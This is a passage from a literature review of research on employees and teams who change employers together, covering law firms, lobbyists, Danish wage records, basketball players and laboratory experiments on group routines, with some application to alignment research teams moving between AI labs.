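Gjerløv-Juel and Dahl (2022), in *High-Performer Mobility to Entrepreneurship and Parent-Firm Performance*, looked for the same kind of harm in 30,911 Danish firms between 2000 and 2013. They tracked each firm's best-paid quarter of employees wherever they went, including to other industries. This let them compare the damage from losing a valuable person with any additional damage from that person starting a competitor.

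Firms that lost well-paid employees tended to close sooner, wherever those employees went. Departures to start-ups in the same industry hurt survival further mainly when the leavers had been with the old firm for a long time. The start-up's size mattered less, and its effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for the leavers' length of service.

This finding may offer another explanation for the most persuasive result in the Dutch study. Partners who have spent nine years together at a firm have each spent at least nine years there, so the effect of shared years is difficult to separate from the effect of individual service. The Danish study finds that length of service matters, even though it does not distinguish people who left in groups from people who left alone. A nine-year group in Amsterdam may have been dangerous to the firm it left because its members knew one another's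 parts in the firm's routines, or because each member had spent those years building client loyalty.

The link with length of service was particularly strong in client-based industries such as accounting and law. Gjerløv-Juel and Dahl suggest that people who have been at a firm for a long time can take clients with them. But they found no additional fall in the old firm's sales in those industries, which weakens that explanation, because a firm that loses clients also loses their fees. Firms that closed have no later sales to measure, so the worst cases may be missing from the sales figures. The researchers say they cannot tell whether replacement costs, disruption or a transfer to the competitor caused the damage.

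They also found that start-ups near the old firm did no more harm to its survival than distant ones, which contradicts the Dutch result. The contradiction is weak because they counted any start-up within 100 kilometres as local, and a circle of that radius covers nearly as much land as the Netherlands. Of the 8,299 well-paid employees who left for start-ups in their own industry, only 308 joined one more than 100 kilometres away.

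The Danish evidence gives less reason to worry that people mostly found companies to escape failing firms, because firms that had been growing lost more of their well-paid employees to start-ups. It doesn't show whether Dutch partners in the 1920s behaved the same way.

### What the partners may have taken with them

The only direct testimony about routines in the Dutch study comes from three interviews. The interviewees described technical routines as highly portable and governance practices as moving with partners. This fits the distinction between operating and higher-order routines, and it may explain why a study of accountants would concentrate on higher-order ones. If any qualified accountant can take auditing technique to a new employer, a competitor can get it by hiring almost any of them. From 1966 the law required accountants to qualify for a licence, and the training included statistical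 sampling and risk analysis, so much of the technique was common to the whole profession.

Three interviews are very little evidence about a period of 106 years, and memories of how a firm used to work may be unreliable. It is also unclear how many partners had to move for governance to move with them. One forceful partner might have established the old firm's promotion rules at a new one. If so, the rules would have moved with an individual, and a group would have done more harm only because it was more likely to include such a person.

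Partners were also unusually able to take governance with them, because they ran the firm. They decided whom to promote and how to share the profits, and any associates who left with them were used to those decisions. Most teams that change employer leave behind the executives who approved their projects and budgets. If the Dutch partners did carry higher-order routines, that gives reason to expect the same of a research group only for decisions the group made itself.

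The membership lists could support a more direct test than dissolution. They recorded who was a partner and who was an associate, so Cattani and colleagues could calculate the number of associates per partner in each firm. That ratio reflects how a firm staffs its work and whom it promotes. If firms founded by groups came to resemble their donors in this ratio more closely than firms founded by single partners did, that would be evidence that groups take a way of running a firm with them, whether or not the donor dissolved. A researcher would have to compare firms of similar size and age, since any small new practice is likely to have few associates.

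## Lawyers who left to found new firms in Silicon Valley

Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, traced the founders of Silicon Valley law firms to their previous employers and compared the new firms with the old ones. Firms founded by the most senior kind of partner resembled their founders' old firms more than other new firms did, both in associates per partner and in the areas of law they practised. These founders seem to have reproduced something of how their old firms worked, although two firms that practise the same kind of law may need similar staffing anyway.

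Phillips used an annual directory of lawyers from 1946 to 1996. The Valley had six law partnerships at the start and 209 at the end, so he could follow almost the whole market from its beginnings. His data cover 513 partnerships, of which 333 failed. In 137 of the 513, at least one founder had worked at another Valley firm within the previous three years. Some of the other founders must have come from firms in San Francisco or further away, but Phillips did not trace them. He counted a firm as failed when it disappeared from the directory or shrank to one lawyer, so amicable break-ups count as failures, as they did in the Dutch accounting study.

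### Rank as a measure of what founders took

Phillips could not observe clients or routines moving, so he used the founder's rank at the old firm to estimate how much had moved. Associates are salaried lawyers who research and draft for the partners. Partners own the firm, supervise associates and deal with clients. Name partners, whose names the firm carries, also sit on its executive committee and typically handle its most important clients. A higher-ranking founder should therefore take more clients and know more about running a firm. Rank is a reasonable measure of the total transfer for this reason, but a poor way to separate the effect of clients from the effect of routines.

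Donor firms were more likely to fail when a name partner left to found a firm. Phillips held constant the share of name partners who left for any reason, so his estimate measures the additional harm when a leaver founds a firm. If one name partner in four leaves, the donor's hazard of failure is about 4.8 times as high when that partner founds a firm as when the partner leaves for another reason. The figure drops to about 2.5 in the full model, which also accounts for how much the new firm's practice areas overlapped with the donor's. The estimate for regular partners was smaller and only marginally significant. The smallest donors failed less often after an associate left to found a firm, perhaps because the two firms helped each other.

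The donor's hazard was about 1.5 times as high when the new firm worked in no more than a quarter of the donor's practice areas, and about seven times as high when it worked in more than half. Competition for clients would produce this pattern, and so would copying, since a firm that closely copies the donor also competes closely with it. On average, a founding multiplied the donor's hazard by about four at first and by about two after seven years.

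Phillips tested whether founders were leaving firms already in trouble, as some of the Dutch partners may have been. He estimated each firm's risk of failure from its size, growth and other characteristics, and found that firms at higher risk were not significantly more likely to produce founders. But this test could miss problems that partners knew about and directories don't record, such as quarrels and unhappy clients. Many founders did come from firms that had failed. Among the yearly observations of new firms with a traced donor, 27% were of firms whose donor had failed in the three years before they opened. Phillips thought it unclear whether disrupted routines had made donors fail, and expected his findings about the new firms to hold up better in other settings than his findings about donors.

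### Inherited advantages and bad habits

A new firm whose founders all came from Valley firms had a hazard of failure nearly 30% lower than one with no such founder, and the advantage was clearest in its first six years. Phillips then compared the 137 new firms whose donors had been traced. Of these new firms, 74 failed. In the table, "marginal" describes a result that would occur between 5% and 10% of the time if there were no real effect.

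| New firm | Compared with | Hazard of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded by a former name partner | Founded by a former associate | 0.44 times | Significant |
| Founded by a former regular partner | Founded by a former associate | 0.54 times | Marginal |
| Donor failed shortly before the founding | Donor did not fail | 2.3 times | Significant |
| Founders from several donors | Founders from one donor | 2.4 times | Marginal |

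Phillips attributes the result on failed donors to founders inheriting bad routines as well as good ones. A partner who learned to manage money at a firm that never chased unpaid bills might run the next firm the same way. Phillips found that the new firms were not in most danger when they were young, as they should have been if the cause was instead a messy break-up that weakened both firms. He could not rule out simpler explanations, such as founders from a failed firm having few clients to bring.

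Firms whose founders came from several donors provide a better test of whether clients or routines matter more. If clients and contacts matter more, a team from three firms should do well, because it can draw on three sets of them. If routines matter more, the team should do worse, because it has to settle whose way of promoting associates and dividing profits to follow. The estimate points towards routines, but it rests on only 19 firms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a hazard 12% lower to one nearly seven times as high. Founders from different firms are also less likely to have worked together, and unfamiliarity could cause trouble even if their old firms had identical routines. On either explanation, an AI lab should not expect a group assembled from several other labs to work like one that arrives from a single lab.

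Most surprisingly, firms founded by former name partners had a higher hazard of failure when the donor was larger. A donor ten times as large went with a hazard about 1.7 times as high for these firms, but only about a quarter as high for firms whose founders had held a lower rank. For a ten-year-old donor, the estimates imply that a name partner's advantage over an associate disappears once the donor has about 30 lawyers.

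Phillips argues that large firms often have cumbersome routines and make up for them with reputation and reserves. A name partner has helped to create those routines and may impose them on a new firm of four people. An associate also benefits from the old firm's reputation after leaving, but is less attached to how it was run. Phillips doubts that large firms were simply pushing out their weaker name partners, since they usually gave them a new title and left the firm's name unchanged. But a name partner might also struggle, even with excellent routines, because their best clients needed more lawyers than a new firm could supply and stayed behind.

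Phillips concludes that "the transfer of resources and routines may occur independent of their usefulness". If he is right, a team can bring its old way of working to a new employer intact and do worse because of it. Inheritance can also help, and not only in law. Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004), in *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, found that disk drive start-ups had stronger know-how if the company their founders left was strong at the time.

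### Women partners in the new firms

In *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (Phillips, 2005), the record of the founder's old firm on promoting women predicted whether women advanced in the new firm. This is better evidence of a copied practice than the new firm's survival, which could be due to clients who followed the founder. Those clients would have no obvious reason to make the new firm promote women at a similar rate.

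The study covers 134 firms founded after 1962 whose donors Phillips traced. For each donor, Phillips calculated the share of years before the founder left in which the firm had at least one woman partner, and the share in which it had women associates. Suppose a founder joined a firm in its fifteenth year and left when it was 20 years old. If the firm had a woman partner only from its fifth year to its tenth, its share is 5/20, or 0.25, although the founder never worked with her. Phillips could therefore separate the firm's history from the founder's own experience of women as leaders.

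New firms were more likely to appoint a woman partner if their donor had had one for more of its history. Holding the donor's record of women partners constant, they were less likely to do so if it had long employed women as associates. The number of years a founder had worked alongside women partners made no significant difference. It did seem to matter in firms founded only by men, but Phillips advised caution about that result because the smaller sample made the models unstable.

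Lawyers who favour promoting women might choose to work at firms that already do so, and founders who had joined firms with women partners were more likely to appoint a woman partner later. Phillips controlled for the proportion of women at each rank when the founder joined the donor firm, and the donor's record still predicted the new firm's behaviour.

The direction of the effect is much more believable than its size, because only 18 of the 134 firms ever listed a woman partner and the main model estimates 30 quantities from those 18 events. Taken literally, the model implies that a firm whose donor had always had a woman partner would appoint one at more than 7,000 times the rate of a firm whose donor never had.

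A comparison with firms that had no traced donor gives some further support. New firms appointed women sooner than firms with no traced donor if their own donor had a record of women partners, and later if it had employed women associates for more than a quarter of its life. Firms whose donors had employed no women at either rank did not differ from those with no traced donor. One would expect these results if a donor's history matters only when it gives founders something to copy.

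Phillips did not identify which practices the founders copied. The ones that helped women might include mentoring and flexible hours. Part-time policies may hurt women, because partners can treat a lawyer who uses them as uncommitted. A founder who copied such a policy to help women could therefore reproduce the old firm's failure to promote them. Other explanations involve no policy. For example, a founder from a firm with many senior women may know more women to recruit as partners.

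Former associates followed the donor's record about three times as strongly as former partners did. This fits badly with the earlier paper's assumption that higher-ranked founders transfer more. Phillips suggests that associates have usually seen only one way of organizing work and gain credibility by resembling an established firm, while partners have debated the alternatives and often leave because they dislike how their firm is run. Craig Johnson, a partner at Wilson Sonsini, the Valley's leading firm, helped found the Venture Law Group partly to change how a firm organizes work, promotes lawyers to partner and divides profits among partners. Journalists reported that clients noticed no change in how they dealt with the firm.

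Rank is therefore a better measure of transfer for some routines than for others. Partners may keep their routines for dealing with clients while deliberately replacing the higher-order routines that governed the old firm. Researchers who leave a lab because they object to how it reviews their work could do the same, since they would have little reason to recreate that review process.

### Founders and the teams they recruit

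Phillips measures the founder's rank, but founders may matter mainly because of the people they bring with them. *What Do I Take With Me?* (Agarwal, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) describes the founder as a catalyst who gets a team to move and passes its knowledge to the new firm. The working-paper version tests this on the US legal services industry, with census records like those Campbell and colleagues used. It reports that the founder's quality affects both the old firm and the new one through the size and tenure of the founding team.

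Suppose two equally able partners leave a firm, one with six colleagues who have been there for ten years and the other with two recent recruits. On this account, the first partner should build the stronger firm and do more damage to the old one. But tenure here means experience in the old organization, and six long-serving people from different departments may have spent little time working together.

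*What Do I Take With Me*, an earlier working paper (2011) with almost the same title, explains why a team's size and experience might affect the donor firm differently. When a team leaves, the donor loses its members' labour and whatever only they know, but both firms can use what the team learned from the donor's practices. The paper uses team size to measure what the donor loses and team experience to measure what both firms can use, and expects size to hurt the donor more.

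However, a large founding team may partly be a sign that clients are coming. A partner who expects to bring a dozen clients can afford to hire more colleagues on the first day than one who expects to bring two. Campbell and colleagues found that lawyers who left to found new firms hurt their old firms more when they had higher earnings, and high earners in law probably have more clients to take.

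### Clients who follow a team

Phillips had no reliable data on clients, and he did not trace lawyers who moved between existing firms, because he would have had to follow thousands of them by hand. Both kinds of data are available for lobbyists. They work in firms much like law firms, and US law requires them to report which clients they represent. Raffiee (2017), in *Employee Mobility and Interfirm Relationship Transfer*, used these reports to follow 1,859 lobbyists through 2,145 changes of firm between 1998 and 2014.

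About 14% of clients followed a departing lobbyist, and in 58% of moves no client did. Each additional half-year that a client had worked with the lobbyist raised the chance of following by about 1.8 percentage points, while each additional half-year with the firm lowered it by about one point. Clients served by larger teams were less likely to follow a member who left.

Clients were much more likely to follow a lobbyist when several members of the team that served them left together. For a client with a 14% chance of following, one more departing team member would raise the chance to about 22% on Raffiee's simplest estimate and about 30% on his fullest. Colleagues who left at the same time but had not worked for that client made no significant difference. In his strictest test, Raffiee compared only clients of the same lobbyist at the same move, which rules out explanations based on the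 lobbyist's talent or the new firm's quality. Each additional team member who left still roughly doubled the odds that the client would follow.

Raffiee points out that client transfer may explain some earlier findings on people who move together, including the Dutch one. This is a serious problem for using those findings to predict what a research team will do. An alignment team has no fee-paying clients to bring, so it should lack any part of the group advantage that comes from clients.

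The explanations based on clients and on routines overlap somewhat, though. Raffiee argues that clients hesitate to follow one person because they can't tell whether that person could do the team's work alone. Larger teams kept their clients especially well when the members were specialists, as one would expect if clients thought the work depended on the whole group. A company may follow four lobbyists to a new firm because those four already have a routine for handling its business. The client would then be paying for a routine that moved with the team.

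### Reputation

A move can also change what outsiders think of a firm, even if nobody there works any differently. *The Credibility of Social Climbing* (Betancourt and Wezel, 2016) studies partners who moved between the Hong Kong offices of international law firms from 1998 to 2008. A low-status firm can gain prestige by hiring from a more prestigious one, but Betancourt and Wezel argue that this works less well if the market thinks the partner moved for some reason other than the new firm's quality. They also found that high-status firms were less likely to lose standing when the market saw a partner's departure this way.

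Reputation could explain some of the survival advantage in Silicon Valley. A former associate of a large, well-known firm can use its name to reassure clients, which fits the finding that associates did better when they came from larger donors. But reputation does not easily explain why name partners from those same firms did worse, since they presumably left with at least as much of it. It also does not easily explain why new firms repeated their donors' records on promoting women.

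## Coworkers who changed employers together in Denmark and in basketball

Most employees have no clients who could follow them to a new job, so if they also gain by moving with colleagues, clients cannot be the only reason moving together matters. Marx and Timmermans (2017), in *Hiring Molecules, Not Atoms*, combined fieldwork with official records on all nongovernmental workers in Denmark to look for this gain. They found that people who moved together earned 5.5% more than people who moved independently.

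Danish registers link each person to a workplace, so researchers can see when two former colleagues move to the same new one. In *New venture dissolution and the comobility of new venture teams*, Eftekhari and Timmermans (2021) study pairs, as the earlier Danish paper did. They explain that two members of a team of three may move together while the third goes elsewhere, which a single figure for the whole team would not show. The registers do not show whether a pair planned the move or happened to answer the same advertisement.

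Eftekhari and Timmermans followed 11,903 people whose start-ups had closed within five years of opening, 18.3% of whom later worked with a former teammate. Pairs who had worked together before the start-up stayed together about two and a half times as often as other pairs. They may have valued their shared experience, but Eftekhari and Timmermans point out that people may also move together out of necessity. Outsiders cannot easily tell what each member of a team contributed, so members may struggle to find work separately. Necessity is unlikely to explain a wage premium, though, since people with few alternatives are in a weak position to ask for more money.

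### What the Danish comparison rules out

Marx and Timmermans found that the premium persisted when they checked in several ways whether people who move together would have been better paid anyway. With strict matching, they compared joint movers with solo movers who had similar recorded characteristics. With worker fixed effects, they compared each person's wages at different times. If an electrician moved alone in 2001 and with a colleague in 2005, the estimate uses the difference between her two wages, so any lasting talent of hers cancels out. With firm fixed effects, they compared workers within the same firm, so the premium cannot arise merely because joint movers choose firms that pay everybody well.

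None of this removes differences between offers. Two people have to accept a joint move, so the offer may have to be better than one that needs to persuade only one person. The electrician may have left alone in 2001 to get away from a bad manager, and left with her colleague in 2005 because the pay was too good for either of them to refuse.

Marx and Timmermans also considered three reasons a new employer might pay joint movers more without valuing what they know as a group, and they report that none accounts for the premium. The employer might want one prized worker and offer that worker's friends good terms as an inducement. It might pay more for a worker whom another has recommended, because it knows more about that person. Or it might be raising pay to fill many posts and happen to hire several people from the same firm.

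Referrals are probably the hardest to dismiss, because registers do not record what people say about their former colleagues. In *You Can Take Them With You*, Muendler, Rauch and Koyama studied new firms in Brazil, where the founders knew some of their recruits personally and were in effect making their own referrals. In their first year, 35% of the new firms with at least five employees hired someone from a founder's last employer. These former coworkers started on wages 8% higher than comparable colleagues at the same firm and were six percentage points less likely to leave before the firm's second year.

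Both differences shrank with time. Muendler and colleagues found that the wage premium fell by half a percentage point a year, which would take 16 years to eliminate it, while the difference in leaving fell by two points a year and would be gone in three years. If founders paid former coworkers more only because they knew them better, the premium should fade once the founders knew everyone else as well, which surely takes less than 16 years. The faster change in leaving fits the referral explanation better, but shared history should also matter less with time, since the other recruits build their own history with the founder.

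The Danish premium appeared across a wide range of occupations, not only among highly skilled workers, and many of those occupations must involve few clients. It was also larger for people whose skills were related but not identical, which suggests that hosts were paying for how people's work fitted together. If they were paying extra only to get more of a scarce skill at once, two welders from the same shipyard should gain at least as much as a welder and the draughtsman who prepared the drawings.

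### What a wage can show

Marx and Timmermans describe their estimate as the "anticipated value" of comobility. An employer usually agrees on a new hire's starting pay before seeing that person work, so the wage reflects what the employer expects to gain. The employer may expect too much, as some of the banks that hired star analysts perhaps did.

Wages also depend on bargaining. Suppose a firm expects three engineers to be worth 30,000 kroner a year more each if it hires them together. If it has plenty of other candidates, it may pay them nothing extra, and a study of wages would miss the advantage. Conversely, a firm that would otherwise have an empty department may pay a premium to three engineers who refuse to come separately, and the study would find an advantage even if they work no better together than strangers would.

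Marx and Timmermans cite Stripe, a payments company that experimented in 2016 with inviting applicants to "bring your own team". An employer that does this presumably values intact teams, but it also lets applicants negotiate as a group, so a higher wage could reflect either the team's value or its bargaining power. Some people might also accept less money to keep working with their friends, in which case the wage premium would understate what the new employer gains.

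Pay also does not measure what a team goes on to do, so a premium paid to a group of alignment researchers would not show that they continued their research agenda.

### Basketball players who moved alone or in groups

Researchers can observe performance directly in professional basketball. Saxton, Campbell and Banerjee (2013), in *Resetting the Shot Clock*, studied players who changed teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) and the players already on the teams they joined. They distinguish location-specific know-how, which depends on the organization, from colleague-specific know-how, which depends on particular people. Knowing a coach's set plays would be location-specific, while knowing that a certain teammate will cut towards the basket after passing would be colleague-specific.

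Someone who changes employer usually loses both kinds of know-how at once. Comparing players who moved alone, moved in a group or stayed helps to separate the two.

| Player | Location-specific know-how | Colleague-specific know-how | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves alone | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Falls |
| Moves in a group | Mostly lost | Partly kept | Falls less |
| Already at the host when a group arrives | Kept | Disrupted | Improves less |

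These results support the idea that teammates who move together bring something valuable they share, but not everything, because players who moved in groups still did worse at first. The basketball study is more informative than the Danish one about what happens after a move because it measures performance directly instead of inferring it from pay.

Selection is probably less of a problem in basketball than in most studies of people who move together. NBA teams can trade most players without their consent, and may put two players into the same deal mainly to make the salaries match, so two players can move together without having chosen to, unlike friends who resign together. But players whose contracts have expired can choose where to go, and some may pick a team to stay with a teammate.

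Saxton and colleagues attribute the incumbents' slower improvement to the disruption of what they knew about one another. Competition for shots could also contribute, because two newcomers who are used to passing to each other may leave fewer shots for everyone else. In that case the incumbents would not have become any less skilled.

An arriving group may also affect who stays. In *Newcomer and Incumbent Exit After Comobility Hiring Events*, Manroop, Brymer and Hill argue that people who move together should be less likely to leave because they support one another, while incumbents should be more likely to leave because the group's arrival unsettles them. They expect both effects to be stronger when the group is larger and includes a leader, and chose college football coaches and law firm partners to test this. The low early turnover among founders' former coworkers in Brazil is consistent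 with the argument about newcomers. If that argument is right, moving together should also help an alignment agenda keep its staff.

Like the analysts' ranking, players' statistics cannot show whether a group kept its own routines. Two teammates who arrive together may still anticipate each other's movements, but they now run the plays their new coach has chosen. Their familiarity helps them perform the new team's routines, and a study of their statistics would count that help as a benefit of moving together.

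### Skills that fit and shared history

A group may be valuable because its members' skills fit together, or because they have learned how to work with one another. A new employer could get the first benefit, but not the second, by hiring strangers. *The value of complementary co-workers* (Neffke, 2019) measured the benefit of skills that fit together, using Swedish records from 2001 to 2010.

Neffke sorted education into 491 tracks, such as a college degree in accounting, and asked which tracks tended to appear in the same workplaces. Let r be the number of times two tracks appear together, divided by the number expected by chance. Neffke defined their synergy as

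r / (r + 1)

so two tracks that appear together exactly as often as chance would predict score 0.5, and two that do so three times as often score 0.75. A worker's synergy with coworkers is the average of these scores across everyone else at the workplace.

People may work together because they do the same job, so high synergy alone does not mean that their skills complement each other. Neffke also measured how far two tracks lead to the same occupations, and called this substitutability. Doctors and medical secretaries often work together but cannot replace one another, so they have high synergy and low substitutability. Neffke defined complementarity as the part of synergy that substitutability does not explain.

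Neffke estimated the effect on wages among men aged 20 to 60 who worked in the private sector and had studied beyond secondary school. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of synergy was associated with 18.1% higher wages, holding substitutability constant, while the same move in substitutability was associated with 4.8% lower wages. The effects had the same directions when Neffke compared the same worker at the same workplace with different coworkers. For college graduates, the wage difference associated with synergy was 47.7%, nearly as large as the average return to a college degree.

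These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5.5% premium in Denmark, because they contrast workers near opposite ends of a scale. But they show that fit could be worth a great deal to people who have never met. Neffke's measure uses only workers' education, so a surgeon and an anaesthetist get the same score on their first day together as after ten years.

This suggests another explanation for the Danish finding about related skills. Joint movers may earn more because each arrives with a colleague whose skills happen to complement their own. Worker fixed effects do not rule this out, since the same person can have well-matched coworkers in one job and poorly matched ones in the next. A better test would compare pairs who arrive from the same team with pairs who have the same combination of skills but arrive from different employers. Any remaining advantage for the former teammates would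 be better evidence that shared history matters.

The Swedish estimates may include some shared history too. Neffke found that workers at the 90th percentile of synergy were 2.5 percentage points less likely to change workplace in a given year than workers at the 10th, against an average rate of 13.7%. High-synergy workers therefore had more time to get to know their coworkers, which may explain some of their higher pay. Neffke also acknowledges that wages depend on bargaining power and that formal education doesn't capture skills learned at work. Both points apply to researchers. Complementarity pays more at higher levels of education, except for postgraduates. Neffke thinks this may be because many people with PhDs accept lower pay to do research.

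*Organizations, teams, and job mobility*, a 2025 study of moves within an organization, found that who had worked with whom explained job changes better than people's occupational skills did. People tended to reunite with former coworkers. They may have done so because they worked well together, or simply because they liked one another or heard about the vacancy from a friend.

The basketball results are the best evidence in these studies that shared history improves the work itself. Every NBA team already has players for each position, so a player who moves alone still joins teammates with complementary skills, but he lacks experience playing with them. Some of the advantage of moving in a group may come from particular players suiting one another unusually well, though that seems unlikely to explain all of it. A research lab is less likely to have every position filled. If it has no engineer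 who can build the tools for a certain kind of experiment, a researcher who arrives alone will have neither a colleague with those skills nor any familiar colleagues, and hiring an engineer from elsewhere would solve only the first problem.

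## Studies in which the routine itself can be observed

Most research on job moves infers what happened to a routine from outcomes such as pay, rankings or a firm's survival. In a handful of studies, researchers observed the routine directly, by recording every move in a card game, filming groups as they built radios or counting the folds in paper boats. Nearly all of these studies are laboratory experiments. The experimenter therefore also decides who works with whom, so the results of a group that stays together can't be due to its members having chosen one another. However, the teams are small and new, and their tasks take only minutes.

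### A card game that produces routines

Cohen and Bacdayan designed a two-player card game for *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* so that they could watch routines form. The six cards are the two, three and four of one red suit and one black suit. Each player holds one card, and the other four lie on the table: one on a space called the target, one face up beside it and two face down. On each turn, a player swaps their card for one on the table or passes. The hand ends when the red two reaches the target. One player may swap with the target only if the two cards match in colour, and the other only if they match in number. The players cannot talk, and they earn money as a pair, with a deduction for every move.

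Egidi (1995), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs, who each played the same 40 hands. In one hand the colour player held the red two, the number player held the black four, the black two lay face up and the black three was on the target. Five pairs solved it in four moves:

1. The colour player swapped the red two for the black two, leaving the red two face up.
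2. The number player picked up the red two.
3. The colour player put the black two on the target, which the rules allow because it replaced another black card.
4. The number player replaced it with the red two, which has the same number.

Another pair made at least 20 moves on the same hand. The short solution starts by giving away the one card the pair needs, which makes sense only if the partner picks it up.

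With practice, Cohen and Bacdayan's pairs became faster and more reliable, and they repeated sequences of moves. Cohen later recalled that experienced players got their next card ready while waiting for a move they knew their partner was about to make. But the pairs also used familiar sequences on hands they could have solved more quickly another way. Egidi and Narduzzo report in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts* that the median pair solved more than a quarter of its hands with variants of the sequence above. The pairs that used the sequence most needed more moves over the whole session.

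How badly people get stuck seems to depend on how they learned. When the target starts with a black three or four, a pair can finish efficiently by two routes. In the black-two route, used in the example, the colour player puts the black two on the target and the number player finishes. In the same-number route, the number player puts down the red card that matches the target's number and the colour player finishes. The deal determines which route is shorter. In Egidi's replication, the same-number route was better in 35% of such hands, and most pairs used the two routes in about the right proportions.

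Egidi and Narduzzo then had one group of pairs practise on 15 hands that suited the black-two route, and another group on 15 that suited the same-number route. Both groups went on to play the same 27 randomly dealt hands. They played these hands differently (p < 0.0001), and nearly half the pairs hardly ever left the route they had learned first.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Hands played by the black-two route | Average moves per hand |
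|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the black-two route | 12 | 92% | 6.1 |
| Kept to the same-number route | 15 | 14% | 6.0 |
| Used both routes and coordinated well | 11 | 42% | 6.2 |
| Used both, first offering each other useful cards | 12 | 60% | 6.6 |
| Only one player learned the second route | 8 | 24% | 6.1 |

This shows very directly that an intact team can carry a way of working into new conditions, whether or not it suits them. Phillips had to infer the same thing from the failure rates of law firms. Similarly, an alignment team that formed its habits on small models it could retrain overnight might keep designing experiments that need ten training runs after moving to a lab where one run takes a month.

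More surprisingly, the last column of the table shows that the pairs that stuck to one route needed no more moves, on average, than the pairs that chose between routes. Egidi and Narduzzo explain that a flexible player's moves are harder for a partner to interpret. If the colour player picks up the face-up card, a partner who knows both routes may not be able to tell which one has begun, while a partner who knows only one doesn't have to work this out. So a host should be slow to correct a new team's inefficient habit, because it may prevent misunderstandings that would waste more effort than the habit does.

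In each of the eight pairs in the bottom row, one player had found the second route, but the partner kept playing the first, and the pair mostly used the first. Knowing the better method was of limited use to a player whose partner didn't share it.

After the game, Egidi and Narduzzo asked players to explain their decisions. In their preliminary analysis, they found that players had no clear idea of the rules they were following, even when they followed them rigidly, so an exit interview would probably have recovered little of the routine. Because the pairs stayed together throughout, the experiment does not show what a player would have done with a new partner.

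### Groups that trained together

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, taught subjects to assemble a transistor radio, some in groups of three and others individually. A week later everyone worked in a group of three, first to recall the procedure and then to build a radio. Those who had trained in a group kept the same partners, while those who had trained individually worked with strangers. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

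Everyone had learned the same task, but only some had learned it alongside the people they now worked with, which is close to the comparison that matters for a lift-out.

Liang and colleagues thought the difference was due to transactive memory, the group's shared sense of who knows what. Nobody can see this directly, so judges watched videotapes of the groups and rated three signs of it: whether members specialized in remembering different parts of the procedure, how smoothly they worked together, and how far they trusted one another's knowledge of the radio. If one member wires the coil while another sorts the resistors, and neither stops to check the other's work, the group should score well on all three.

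Liang and colleagues then tested whether these ratings explained the benefit of training together. If training together helps only by building transactive memory, two groups with equal ratings should build equally good radios, however they trained. The researchers concluded that transactive memory was the main reason for the benefit. They also examined social factors, which matter because people who have trained together may like each other more and try harder.

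This part of the argument is weaker than the comparison of radios. The experimenters assigned people to a kind of training but could not assign them a level of transactive memory. The judges also rated the groups as they worked, and a group probably looks coordinated and trusting because its radio is going well.

Moreland and colleagues tested whether training in a group teaches general teamwork skills that would help people with any partners. In one of the follow-up experiments that Lewis and Herndon (2011) cite in their review of the field, they trained some people in groups and then reshuffled them into new ones. The reshuffled groups did no better than groups whose members had trained individually, so the benefit depended on the particular partners. For a host, this suggests that hiring five people with general teamwork experience is a poor substitute for hiring five who are used to working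 together.

Lewis and Herndon report that later research, in laboratories and in real workplaces, has consistently linked transactive memory to better group performance. These studies don't establish how long a familiar group keeps its advantage. The strangers in Liang's study had just met, and they built one radio. Given several months, they would have learned who was good at what, and a host that hires people individually can usually wait that long if the work will take years.

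### When only part of a group stays together

Real lift-outs are often incomplete. Someone has a family reason to stay or gets a better counter-offer, and the host fills the gap with one of its own people. In *Group cognition, membership change, and performance* (2007), Lewis and colleagues found that groups that mix old and new members can have a problem that neither intact teams nor groups of strangers have. The mixed groups tended to keep using the division of knowledge that the old members had developed, and their performance suffered.

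Suppose a team of three consists of a programmer, a statistician and someone who knows the data. The statistician stays at the donor, and the host supplies an excellent programmer who knows little statistics. The two original members still leave all the programming to the one who has always done it, and they give the newcomer the statistics because that is the vacant role. The team now does its statistics badly and wastes its best programmer. Three strangers would have had to start by asking one another what they could do, and would have found the problem within an hour.

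In a second experiment, Lewis and colleagues told the old members to reflect, before starting the task, on what the group collectively knew, and groups that did this avoided the inefficiency. A host could run the same exercise in an afternoon, though the old members of a real team may be less willing to reconsider who does what when their standing depends on it.

*The Microevolution of Routines* reports a related difficulty from an experiment in which groups of three developed routines for solving problems. When two members had a strong relationship that left out the third, those two solved problems consistently, but the group as a whole was less able to apply its routines. Two researchers who move together and join a third person at the host could easily become such a pair. They would keep their way of working, and a visitor might conclude that the transfer had succeeded even though the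 third person had never really become part of the routine.

High status also caused trouble, because high-status members had too much influence on how their groups solved problems. Groups with such a member used their routines less consistently, and their members kept less of the routine when they later made decisions alone. Many lift-outs are built around a prominent leader, so a team's routine may be less consistent than its reputation suggests, and the members may be less able to continue without the leader.

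### One person who changes groups

If each member of a team knows only their own part of a routine, someone who moves alone should not be able to bring all of it. Kane, Argote and Levine tested this fairly directly in *Knowledge Transfer Between Groups via Personnel Rotation* (2005). The blog post *Describe Kane et al (2005) and maybe Levine & Choi (2009)* (2014) describes the experiment's design and main figures.

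The subjects made paper boats on small assembly lines. Some groups learned a seven-fold method and others a 12-fold one. The seven-fold method was much more efficient overall, but it included one awkward fold, which the member in the middle of the line had to make. The experimenters then swapped the middle members of two groups, so a newcomer who knew the seven-fold method might join a group that used 12 folds, or the other way round.

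They also varied whether the two groups felt like a single group. In some sessions, both groups shared a name, sat mixed together and earned more if both did well. In others, they had different names, sat apart and earned rewards separately.

Groups almost never adopted a newcomer's method when it was worse than their own. When it was better, they adopted it about 70% of the time if they shared an identity with the newcomer and about 25% of the time if they did not. So one person can carry a routine to another group and get the group to use it. This is better evidence that people carry routines than anything in the studies of banks or law firms, because the experimenters chose who moved and could see how each group folded its boats.

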